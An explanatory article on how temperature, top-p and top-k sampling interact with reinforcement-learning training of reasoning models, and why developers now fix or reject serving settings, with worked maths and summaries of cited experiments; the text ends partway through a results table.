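# Reasoning models trained and served at sampling settings fixed by their developers

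## How a model's next word is chosen, and who sets the rules for choosing it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a probability for each small unit of text that could come next. A separate, much simpler procedure called the sampler picks one unit according to those probabilities. The software adds that unit to the text, and the cycle repeats. The sampler has a few settings, the best known of which is temperature. For years, anyone who built a product on a commercial model could adjust these settings freely.

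Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a problem, using a sampler with particular settings, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Several developers now tell users to keep to particular settings when they run the finished model, and some have removed the controls.

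### From scores to one token

The units are tokens: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

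Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Token i is exp((z_i − z_j)/T) times as likely as token j, so T = 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

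| Setting | Token A (logit 2) | Token B (logit 1) | Token C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A is about 2.7 times as likely as B at T = 1, 5.3 times as likely at T = 0.6, and 1.9 times as likely at T = 1.5. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. The last row shows greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The formula approaches this result as T falls towards 0. At T = 0 it would require dividing by zero, so software generally treats that setting as an instruction to decode greedily.

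Differences of this size are mostly harmless at a single step, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens. Over a hundred steps like the one in the table, C would be chosen about nine times at T = 1 and about three times at T = 0.6. Each token also becomes part of the input for every later step, so one unusual choice early in the text can change the rest of it.

### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

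Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the small probabilities of absurd continuations add up. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022), a comparison of methods for producing text from a model, gives this as the likely reason that sampling from the full distribution can produce incoherent or off-topic text. The usual remedy is truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling.

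Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. With k = 2 and T = 1, the three-token example gives A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27. With k = 1, top-k is the same as greedy decoding.

Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities together reach p, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method, estimated that there can be anywhere from one to a thousand plausible candidates, which is why a fixed k fits badly. In its comparisons, text from top-k sampling or from maximising probability was too predictable compared with human writing, text from untruncated sampling was too improbable, and nucleus sampling performed best overall.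 Those experiments predate reasoning models by years. Truncation was introduced as a way to improve the text produced by an already trained model, and the paper does not tie the value of p to how the model was trained.

The effect of top-p can depend on whether the software applies it before or after temperature. In the example, with p = 0.95, A and B together reach only 0.91 at T = 1, so top-p keeps all three tokens. At T = 0.6 they reach 0.97, so if the software applies temperature first, top-p keeps only those two and C can never appear. The documentation of Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, gives the order as top-k, then top-p, then temperature. In that order, top-p uses the unscaled probabilities, so C remains possible at every temperature above zero and has a 3 per cent chance at T = 0.6. "Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95" can therefore describe two different samplers, and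 a developer who publishes those numbers without the order has not specified which one.

The draw also needs a source of randomness, which someone can control too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts a watermark into generated text. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka understands it, a secret key and the last few tokens together seed the random numbers. This biases the choice among high-scoring candidates in a way that only someone with the key can detect statistically, and no single choice looks odd. The watermark depends on the sampler working as Anthropic expects, and Anthropic acknowledges in the November 3, 2026 entry of its *Claude Platform release notes* that on Claude Sonnet 4.6, text from a request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k might not carry the watermark.

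### How reinforcement learning uses the sampler

A language model first learns to predict existing text, a stage in which the sampler plays no part. Reinforcement learning uses text that the model generates. The model is then called a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. For each problem, such as a math problem with a known answer, the training software samples several complete attempts, called rollouts, at a chosen training temperature. A checker scores them, perhaps 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. A simple scheme subtracts this average from each score, which gives 0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the weights (the network's learned numbers) to make the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in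 the wrong ones less likely. The software then samples again from the updated model. Only text that the sampler drew can be scored, and with perfectly greedy decoding all eight rollouts would be identical, so there would be nothing to compare. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI had trained its o1 models by reinforcement learning to use chains of thought.

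### Five degrees of fixing

A model's serving settings are the temperature and truncation used when the finished model answers users. Both the developer, who trained the model, and the operator, who builds on it or runs it for others, have a claim to choose these settings. How much the developer can enforce its choice depends on how the operator gets access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with any sampler. A hosted model is available only through the provider's interface (its API), and the provider decides which settings it accepts.

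Before September 2024, the main commercial interfaces let operators set the temperature. OpenAI's API reference, as a user quoted it in *Temperature docs for 1 max vs 2 max*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gave a range from 0 to 2, said that higher values make the output more random, and suggested changing temperature or top-p but not both. OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview on September 12 of that year, and the documentation for its reasoning models, as quoted in the forum thread *Why is the temperature and top_p of o1 models fixed to 1*, listed both values as fixed at 1. Developers' policies since then have ranged from suggesting a value to refusing every other one. It helps to distinguish five cases: a default, a recommendation, a warning, a value the service silently ignores, and a value it rejects with an error.

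Operators can override the default temperature, but it applies whenever they don't send a value of their own. In OpenAI's old reference, the default was 1. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software that calls language models, includes leaving the temperature out, because defaults differ between providers and can change when a model does. It recommends writing the temperature into every request, but notes that this advice may become obsolete for certain reasoning models because OpenAI has removed the parameter from them.

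With a recommendation, the developer publishes a value and asks operators to use it. Moonshot, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5, recommends temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, but it cannot enforce these values on other people's machines, and the tools operators use have their own defaults. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026), a test of five open-weight coding models on a single machine, ran Kimi-K2.5 through Aider, a code-editing program that sends temperature 0 by default. Generation stalled for minutes at a time until the test replaced Aider's value with Moonshot's. The paper concludes that publishers' recommended parameters "are not optional". This is a claim about the consequences of using other values, drawn from one model on one machine, and operators are still free to use them.

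Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping temperature at 1.0, and warns that lower values may lead to looping (repeating the same passage or reasoning step) or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The guide says that earlier models often benefited from adjusting the temperature. Unlike a bare recommendation, the warning makes a factual claim about what may go wrong, which other people can test.

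When a service silently ignores a sampling setting, the request succeeds but the setting has no effect. *Thinking Mode*, a documentation page from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists temperature and top-p among the parameters that are ignored while the model is reasoning, and explains that they don't return an error so that existing software remains compatible. However, an operator who sends a value of 0.2 and gets fluent text back may wrongly conclude that the setting is working. Google's API for Gemini 3.6 Flash also ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Google advises operators who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that an operator places ahead of the conversation.

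Rejecting the request is the strictest option. The service returns HTTP 400, the standard web code for an invalid request, and generates nothing. Anthropic does this for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Google has announced that future generations of Gemini will return an error if a request includes these parameters. Rejection breaks programs that would keep running if the service ignored the value, but the operator learns that the setting was not applied.

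Some services restrict different settings to different degrees. According to a later Chinese-language version of the same documentation, DeepSeek's *思考模式* ("thinking mode"), the service still ignores temperature, but its handling of top-p now depends on the model. In thinking mode, the service accepts top-p values from 0.95 to 1.0 for deepseek-flash and treats anything lower as 0.95. For deepseek-v4-pro in the same mode, it ignores the operator's top-p and uses 0.95 when the model can call external tools and 1.0 when it cannot. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, that model ignores custom temperatures but returns an error for custom frequency and presence penalties, two settings that lower the scores of tokens already in the text.

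A gateway, an intermediary service that passes requests on to providers, can make a model's fixed temperature look adjustable. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, set temperature to 0 on every call to make each provider's output as repeatable as possible. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the parameter, and a direct call that includes it returns an HTTP 400 error. The experiment, however, sent its calls through a gateway. On June 17, 2026, the experiment's author tried a temperature of 1.5 on GPT-5.5 through the gateway, which accepted the request, but the model still sampled at its internal default.

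Researchers ordinarily set the temperature to 0 to keep a model's output nearly constant while they measured something else. They lose that control when developers fix the sampling settings, though operators may not miss it. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured the longest row of identical items that each of 205 models could count exactly. To see how much the results varied between runs, they rescanned the critical range five times in each of ten models. Nine of the ten offered no temperature control, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be set to 0 for comparison. In the nine, the measured limit varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 6 per cent. That variation is tolerable for their purpose, but they had to repeat the scans to find out how large it was.

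### Weights, or weights and a sampler

A downloaded set of weights computes the same logits for a given text, whatever the sampler later does with them. In reinforcement learning, however, the checker scores finished texts rather than logits, and the weights and a sampler produce those texts together. Treating the weights alone as what was trained, and temperature as an outside control that belongs to whoever runs the model, therefore leaves out the sampler's role in training.

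The same weights can behave quite differently under different samplers. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models compressed to very low numerical precision, ran a 32-billion-parameter model at two bits per weight. The model wrote about 10,200 tokens per answer at temperature 0 and about 7,300 at temperature 0.6, so the study treats temperature as part of its evaluation protocol, to be held fixed and reported. That is a sensible rule for comparing experiments, but it doesn't settle who should control the setting, which depends on what the developer trained. If the developer trained only the weights, a service that rejects an operator's temperature takes away a control that was the operator's to use. But an operator who changes the temperature is running a system that nobody trained if the developer trained the weights together with a sampler.

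## What the mathematics says about training at one temperature and serving at another

Because the sampler helps produce the texts that reinforcement learning scores, temperature sits inside the quantity that training maximises, the average score. Write θ for the weights, x for a problem, y for a complete text and R(x, y) for the checker's score. If π_θ,T(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when its sampler runs at temperature T, the objective is

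$$J_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta,T}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

where E stands for an average, first over problems and then over texts. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, give the usual form of this objective, which has no T in it and so amounts to fixing T at 1. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) makes the dependence explicit and gives the policy two subscripts, one for the weights and one for the temperature. The same weights generally have a different expected score at each temperature.

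### The gradient for one token

Training adjusts the weights in the direction that increases J_T. The scores of finished texts don't depend on the weights, but the probabilities of those texts do. A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so the gradient of J_T is the average, over sampled texts, of the score times the gradient of log π_θ,T(y | x). This is the REINFORCE estimator, and software can compute it from the sampled texts alone. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which for a single token i is z_i/T minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_j/T) over the vocabulary. Differentiating gives

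$$\nabla_\theta \log p_i = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\nabla_\theta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\nabla_\theta z_j\Big)$$

The bracket compares the chosen token's logit with the average logit, weighted by the probabilities at temperature T. Training raises the chosen token's logit relative to this average after a successful attempt and lowers it after a failed one.

The factor 1/T makes each push larger at low temperatures. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, if the sampler picks B, the gradient with respect to B's logit is 0.76 at T = 1 and 1.41 at T = 0.6. But the sampler picks B in only 15 per cent of draws at T = 0.6, compared with 24 per cent at T = 1, so the size of one push is a poor guide to the overall effect.

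With only two tokens, one right and one wrong, expected reward rises with the gap between their logits at a rate of p(1 − p)/T, where p is the right token's probability at the training temperature T. If the right token has probability 0.9 at T = 1, the rate is 0.04 at T = 0.6, 0.09 at T = 1 and 0.10 at T = 1.5. If it has probability 0.4 at T = 1, the rates at those temperatures are 0.37, 0.24 and 0.16. A low training temperature thus weakens learning where the model is already mostly right and strengthens it at this near-tie, while a high one does the reverse.

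### Two probabilities for the same token

The gradient formula assumes that the trainer, the software that computes the updates, uses the same probabilities as the sampler. Training is then on-policy, and the bracket averages to zero over the sampler's draws, so two equally good tokens receive no net push. If the sampler instead runs at T = 0.6 while the trainer computes probabilities at T = 1, the trainer might give the likelier of two tokens a probability of 0.9, but the sampler picks it 97.5 per cent of the time. Even if both tokens lead to success equally often, a constant positive score then widens the gap between their logits, with an average push of 0.075.

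Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) call this term the drift in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The drift pulls the trainer's distribution toward the sampler's where the expected advantage (the score minus the average for its group of rollouts) is positive, and pushes the two apart where it is negative. Subtracting the group's average doesn't remove the drift, because the advantages average to zero over the whole problem but not at a point halfway along a promising solution or just after a mistake.

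PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, add a second place where the temperatures must match. Both generate a batch of text and then make several updates from it, so the weights come to differ from those that produced the text. They track this difference with a ratio, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* defines as the current policy's probability for a token divided by the old policy's. The ratio should start at 1. When it leaves a fixed range, say 0.8 to 1.2, clipping stops updates from pushing it further in that direction.

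If the sampler reports its probabilities at T = 0.6 and the trainer computes the current ones at T = 1, the less likely of the two tokens above has a ratio of 0.1/0.025, or about 4, before the model is updated. If the attempt succeeded, the clipping rule treats the token's probability as already raised far enough and doesn't raise it further. If the attempt failed, the ratio isn't clipped, and the push to lower the token's probability is about four times as strong as normal. Over many updates, this would suppress unusual choices whether or not they were good.

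The trainer can instead recompute the old probabilities itself, also at T = 1. Every ratio then starts at exactly 1 and the logs look normal, but the drift remains because the texts were sampled at T = 0.6. To optimise the policy that produced the texts, the trainer has to divide its logits by the sampling temperature in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

Importance sampling can in principle correct for sampling at one temperature and optimising the policy at another. It multiplies each update by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Over long texts, however, the product of many such ratios becomes extremely large or small, and clipping the ratios reintroduces some of the bias.

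Practitioners accounted for sampling temperature in training code long before reasoning models. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructed OpenAI's 2019 code for training on human preferences, which divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. In an informal test without this division, the KL divergence (a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting distribution) rose faster than expected and performance fell.

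Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a more systematic example in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model write solutions, then trained it to make the correct and sufficiently short ones more likely, scoring them at T = 1. Rollouts at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 led to excessively short answers and worse performance, in some cases collapse. At 1.2 and 1.5, the training loss kept climbing instead of converging. The drift would explain both failures. This method trains only on successes, so every update pulls the model toward the distribution its solutions were sampled from. Sampling below T = 1 always makes that distribution sharper than the model's own, however sharp the model has become, and sampling above 1 always makes it flatter.

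Zhao and colleagues conclude that the rollout temperature should be 1.0, but their proof supports only the narrower claim that it should match the temperature at which the trainer scores the text. The proof does not rule out a trainer that divides the logits by 0.6 in both sampling and scoring. Their standard rollouts also used top-p 0.95, so even their successful runs at 1.0 were not exactly on-policy.

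### Tokens the sampler has removed

Top-p and top-k cause a harder problem than temperature does because they set some probabilities to zero. In the three-token example, top-k with k = 2 raised A and B to 0.73 and 0.27, but a trainer that uses the full vocabulary still gives them 0.67 and 0.24, and gives C 0.09. The ratio for every token that the sampler can pick therefore starts at 0.91. That is tolerable for one token, but the ratios multiply over a long text. If the sampler kept 99 per cent of the probability at each step, the ratio for a thousand-token text would start at about 0.00004.

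The effect on C is worse. The sampler never picks C, so no rollout can show that it is a bad choice. But the trainer's average includes C, and lowering A or B after a failed attempt makes C relatively more likely. Failures therefore move probability into the tail that truncation was meant to exclude. Importance sampling can't correct this either, because it only reweights sampled tokens and C is never sampled.

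DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a fix called Keep Sampling Mask. DeepSeek wanted truncation during training, because without it the sampler occasionally picks an extremely improbable token, which then becomes a training target. The report acknowledges that truncation gives the old and current policies different sets of possible tokens, which violates the assumptions of importance sampling and destabilises training. The fix is to record which tokens survived at each step and apply the same mask when the trainer computes the current policy's probabilities. With M for the recorded set, the trainer uses

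$$\pi^{M}_{\theta,T}(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j \in M}\exp(z_j/T)}\quad\text{for } i \in M$$

and zero for every other token. In the example, C drops out of the sum, the ratios for A and B start at 1, and a failed attempt no longer lifts C's logit directly. The report says that top-p combined with the mask helped keep the language of the output consistent during training, and attaches no number to the claim. The mathematical case for the mask is strong with or without one. It also means that DeepSeek optimised a policy that included the truncation.

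One precedent for this idea is NLPO, an algorithm introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). It computes a top-p set from a periodically refreshed copy of the policy and gives zero probability to every token outside it. Another is *fixing issue 46*, a proposed change to an open-source training library, which would apply temperature, top-p and top-k by default when computing the log-probabilities of a response.

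Even when the sampler reports the correct probabilities, training can suffer if the trainer computes its own differently. Many training systems generate rollouts with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a user reported that training had become worse after an update. Replies pointed to a change in vLLM's "processed logprobs", which now reflect top-k and top-p filtering as well as temperature. This matches Li and colleagues' recommendation that the sampler report the distribution it actually drew from. But if the trainer still computes its probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the ratio between the two mixes filtered and unfiltered probabilities.

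### Mismatch with every setting the same

The probabilities used to generate text and to compute gradients can differ slightly even when both use T = 1 and no truncation, because large training systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently.

Qi and colleagues blame the number format. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, so the next value it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 for FP16, which has 10 bits. Switching to FP16 brought the two programs much closer together and made training more stable with several algorithms and model families. To measure the numerical gap on its own, they generated text at temperature 1.0 without top-p, because the two distributions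 wouldn't have been directly comparable at the model's recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95.

The disagreements are usually tiny, but they can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the vLLM run improved at first but began to degrade after step 280. Its score on validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run reached 0.534. In a separate GRPO experiment on a smaller model, the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, and the usual KL measures stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps although the reward was already falling, so a trainer can optimise the wrong policy for some time before its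 standard diagnostics show it.

Rounding is not the whole explanation. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. A small rounding difference can change which subnetworks run, and the two programs then disagree sharply. The study measures the disagreement in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If the trainer gives a token probability p, and its log-odds exceed the generator's by ε, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's is

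$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

The same ε therefore barely changes the ratio for a token with p near 1 but can change it greatly for an unlikely token. In one trained model, the average of e^ε was about 7 but the average of its square was about 9 million, so a few tokens could dominate an exactly corrected update. Practical methods cap the correction to prevent this, which introduces some bias. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as the trainer's confidence in the token rises.

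Their formula also shows how a temperature error differs from a rounding error. In their measurements of rounding, ε has a median of zero, and its spread changes by less than a factor of two between tokens the model is nearly sure of and tokens it finds unlikely. When there are only two possible tokens, sampling at temperature T instead of 1 divides the log-odds by T. Sampling at T = 0.6 gives an ε of −1.5 for a token with probability 0.9 and −4.6 for one with probability 0.999. For the less likely token, ε is positive. A temperature error therefore has a consistent direction and grows with the model's confidence, so it can't average out over many tokens as rounding errors partly can.

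The right correction depends on where a mismatch comes from. Li and colleagues distinguish numerical discrepancy, which stays roughly constant during training, from policy lag, which arises when the generator runs on outdated weights and grows as the trainer moves away from them. They tested both in short runs on arithmetic puzzles with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Matched training reached 46.5 per cent accuracy. With a generator compressed to 8-bit numbers, uncorrected training reached 26.4 per cent, and subtracting the drift restored accuracy to 46.5 per cent. With an outdated generator, the same subtraction reached only 12.2 per cent, and combining it with importance sampling reached 32.0 per cent. All their samplers ran at temperature 1 without truncation, so they didn't test a temperature mismatch. Such a mismatch would probably combine both difficulties, because it persists after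 every synchronisation of the weights and its effect changes as the model becomes more confident.

Some systems discard texts with too much mismatch. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report describes dropping failed responses, but not successful ones, when the current policy has moved too far from the probabilities that the generator reported. *CARM* (2026) tested that asymmetry using its own mismatch score. On competition mathematics, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 60.3 per cent when only failed responses could be dropped and 75.6 per cent when successful ones could be dropped too. A correct answer can still be a poor training example if the current model would almost never write it.

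Qi and colleagues also describe a deployment gap, which correcting the gradient doesn't close. The weights that are best under the trainer's probabilities may not be best under the slightly different probabilities of the program that serves users. The same is true when training and serving use different temperatures, which usually changes the probabilities much more than rounding errors do.

### Moving the temperature into the weights

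A developer can build a fixed temperature T into a model's weights and leave the sampler at temperature 1. In most language models, the last layer computes the logits as z = Wh + b, where h is the vector that the rest of the network produces, W is a matrix of weights and b is an optional vector of constants. Dividing W and b by T changes the logits to z/T, so sampling at temperature 1 gives exactly the probabilities that the original model had at temperature T. Given the same preceding tokens, both models compute the same h, so the probabilities match at every token and no test of the outputs could distinguish the models.

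A developer could train at 0.6, rescale the last layer and publish the model with a recommended temperature of 1.0. Temperatures are therefore not comparable between models, since each is relative to the scale of that model's logits. For a given model, the important quantity is the serving temperature divided by the training temperature, so training at 1.2 and serving at 0.6 is equivalent to rescaling the trained model and serving it at 0.5. Rescaling also means that training can in principle reach the same policies at any temperature. In practice the choice still affects the result, because the same starting weights produce different texts and gradients at each temperature.

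Some architectures complicate the rescaling. Models with tied embeddings use one matrix both to read tokens in and to compute logits, so dividing it by T would also change the input. The developer can store a separate copy for the output or scale the vector h just before the last layer. Other models cap their logits with a formula such as c·tanh(u/c), where u is the raw value and c the limit. The developer would have to divide both u and c by T, and c is usually a fixed constant of the architecture rather than a trained weight. For example, with u and c both at 30, the capped logit is 22.8, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 38.1, but dividing only u by 0.6 gives 27.9. Temperature 0 can't be absorbed into the weights because they would have to be infinite. Even where the algebra is exact, rescaled numbers may round differently in a 16-bit format.

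Truncation can't be folded into the last layer this way. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so no finite weights can reproduce the zeros of top-p or top-k. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines each truncation rule by an "active set" that depends on all the preceding text, so a token can survive in one context and be cut in another. Dividing W by a constant can't reproduce this, because it treats every context alike. Further training might teach a model to make its tail very small, but that would only approximate truncation. If a developer trained with top-p 0.95, the published weights alone don't include that truncation.

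### Whether the training temperature is the best one to serve at

In this example, two steps in a solution each have one right token and one wrong one. At T = 1, the right token has probability 0.9 at the first step and 0.4 at the second. The table also gives the chance of getting a ten-step solution entirely right if nine steps are like the first and one is like the second.

| Setting | Right token at 0.9 | Right token at 0.4 | All ten steps right |
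|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| T = 0.6 | 0.975 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Lowering the temperature helps where the model prefers the right token and hurts where it prefers the wrong one. Greedy decoding, the extreme case, makes the second step fail every time. The best temperature for the whole solution is close to 0.5, and the calculation doesn't use the training temperature. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* derives the general pattern. As T rises from zero, the probability of a given text typically rises and then falls, unless the text consists entirely of the model's top choices, in which case it only falls. Different texts are most probable at different temperatures, so a model with more near-ties on the way to its answers will tend to do better at a higher setting.

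One good mathematical argument supports serving at the training temperature. Suppose training has found the best possible weights for the objective J_T. Serving them at another temperature T′ is equivalent to multiplying the last layer by T/T′ and serving at T. Those rescaled weights were also available during training, so by assumption they score no higher. If the weights are fully optimised, therefore, no other temperature can beat the training temperature on the training objective.

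Real training runs don't meet that condition. They stop when the budget runs out or the scores level off, and many penalize moving too far from the original model. If the ten-step model had trained at T = 1, its better result at 0.5 would mean that training had left room for improvement, and more training might make that improvement by widening the gaps between logits. Policies often sharpen during reinforcement learning, sometimes until they lose nearly all variety (entropy collapse). Serving at a temperature below the training temperature can provide some of the missing sharpening without more training.

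Operators may also have a goal other than the training objective. For example, someone who can check answers automatically might request eight attempts and keep any that is correct. On the step where the right token has probability 0.4, the chance that at least one of eight attempts picks it is 98 per cent at T = 1, 96 per cent at T = 0.6 and zero under greedy decoding. Users' problems also have a different mix of easy steps and near-ties from the training problems. The policy depends on the temperature, but it doesn't follow that the training temperature is the best one for serving. A developer or operator has to measure which temperature works best. Zhao and colleagues insist on 1.0 for rollouts but evaluated their finished models at 0.6 with top-p 0.95.

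## Experiments that vary the temperature during training

The training temperature determines which solutions a model learns from. Developers use it to control exploration, meaning how often rollouts contain token choices that the model doesn't already favour. In 2025, several groups trained copies of one model at different temperatures and usually found that 0.6, a common serving temperature, was too low for training. A comparison in *TGRL* (2026) suggests that the exact value matters less than those results implied, provided that the rollouts for each problem differ enough. The best-documented of these experiments tested every trained model at one serving temperature, so they don't show whether a model works best at its own training temperature.

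### Entropy collapse

For a single step of a text, the entropy of the policy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Researchers track its average over all the tokens in the rollouts. An average of 0.3 is what you would get if every step were a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 91% and 9%, although real text mixes many nearly certain tokens with a few uncertain ones.

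Reinforcement learning tends to lower this average. The tokens the model already favours appear in most of the successful rollouts. On average they gain nothing over equally good alternatives, but in a finite batch, one of two equally good tokens will appear in more successes by chance and gain probability. Later batches can't easily reverse this, because the other token now appears in fewer rollouts. The next batch is therefore less varied. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of common training techniques, describes a feedback loop in which falling entropy reduces exploration, and reduced exploration further reinforces the most likely patterns. Entropy collapse is the end of this process, when the policy is almost deterministic.

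Learning then stalls because GRPO and similar algorithms learn from differences within a group of rollouts. If the model solves a problem with probability q, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

If a model solves a problem with probability q, the chance that eight sampled answers include both correct and incorrect ones is 99 per cent at q = 0.5, 57 per cent at q = 0.9, and 8 per cent at q = 0.99 or q = 0.01. When all eight answers get the same score, the problem contributes nothing to the update. This happens with most groups from a collapsed policy, because it solves some problems nearly every time and fails others nearly every time.

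A higher training temperature slows this down by keeping rare choices in the rollouts. Suppose a problem can only be solved by an approach whose first token has fallen to a probability of 1 per cent at T = 1. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts tries this approach is about 8 per cent at T = 1, 31 per cent at T = 1.5 and 0.4 per cent at T = 0.6.

The temperature can't be raised indefinitely because the model becomes too likely to draw absurd tokens. If a step has one sensible token and 100,000 absurd ones whose logits are all 20 lower, the chance of drawing an absurd token is 0.02 per cent at T = 1, 0.6 per cent at T = 1.2 and 14 per cent at T = 1.5. Over thousands of tokens, even a 0.6 per cent chance puts some nonsense in nearly every rollout. Once the text becomes incoherent, all the attempts fail, and identical scores again leave nothing to learn from. The example also suggests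 why models can tolerate large increases in temperature and then fail abruptly.

The usefulness of this variety is also limited. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls temperature sampling the most basic form of exploration and notes that it doesn't systematically encourage deep or structural exploration. A higher temperature makes every token less predictable, whether the token affects the proof strategy or only the choice of synonym.

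### Comparisons of fixed temperatures

*TGRL* trains on two groups of rollouts, one sampled at a low temperature and the other at a higher exploration temperature. One experiment, on a 4-billion-parameter model, held the low temperature at 0.3 and tried exploration temperatures of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Over the first 150 training steps, performance collapsed only when the gap between the two temperatures was too small. An exploration temperature of 1.2 gave the fastest early learning, but every setting from 1.0 to 1.6 remained competitive for much of the run, and the runs at 1.4 and 1.6 ended with strong rewards and short responses.

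This working range is much wider than the earlier single-temperature experiments would suggest. However, the group at 0.3 supplies coherent attempts throughout, which may be why training still works with the other group at 1.6. A model trained entirely at 1.6 might not learn well. The sweep is also short, and *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) warns that early differences between temperatures are often negligible and that their ranking can reverse later in training.

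In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared rollout temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 on an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model. They trained it only on math problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested it on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. Sampling at 1.0 gave lower test accuracy early in training but larger gains by the end. At 0.6, the policy either started with very low entropy or lost nearly all of it within about 100 steps. Using more rollouts per problem or larger batches had only a minor effect on entropy, so drawing more rollouts was not a substitute for a higher temperature.

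He and colleagues present the comparison as curves, without a table of scores, and each point averages only eight attempts per problem. Both runs used an automatic bonus that held entropy near 0.2, yet the run at 0.6 still learned more slowly. This strengthens the case against training at 0.6, but it also suggests that a higher temperature has benefits that average entropy doesn't measure.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a fuller comparison in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and ran one stage of math-only reinforcement learning at three temperatures. They tested the resulting models on two years of AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Their default serving temperature was 0.6, with top-p 0.95.

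| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| Trained at 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| Trained at 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
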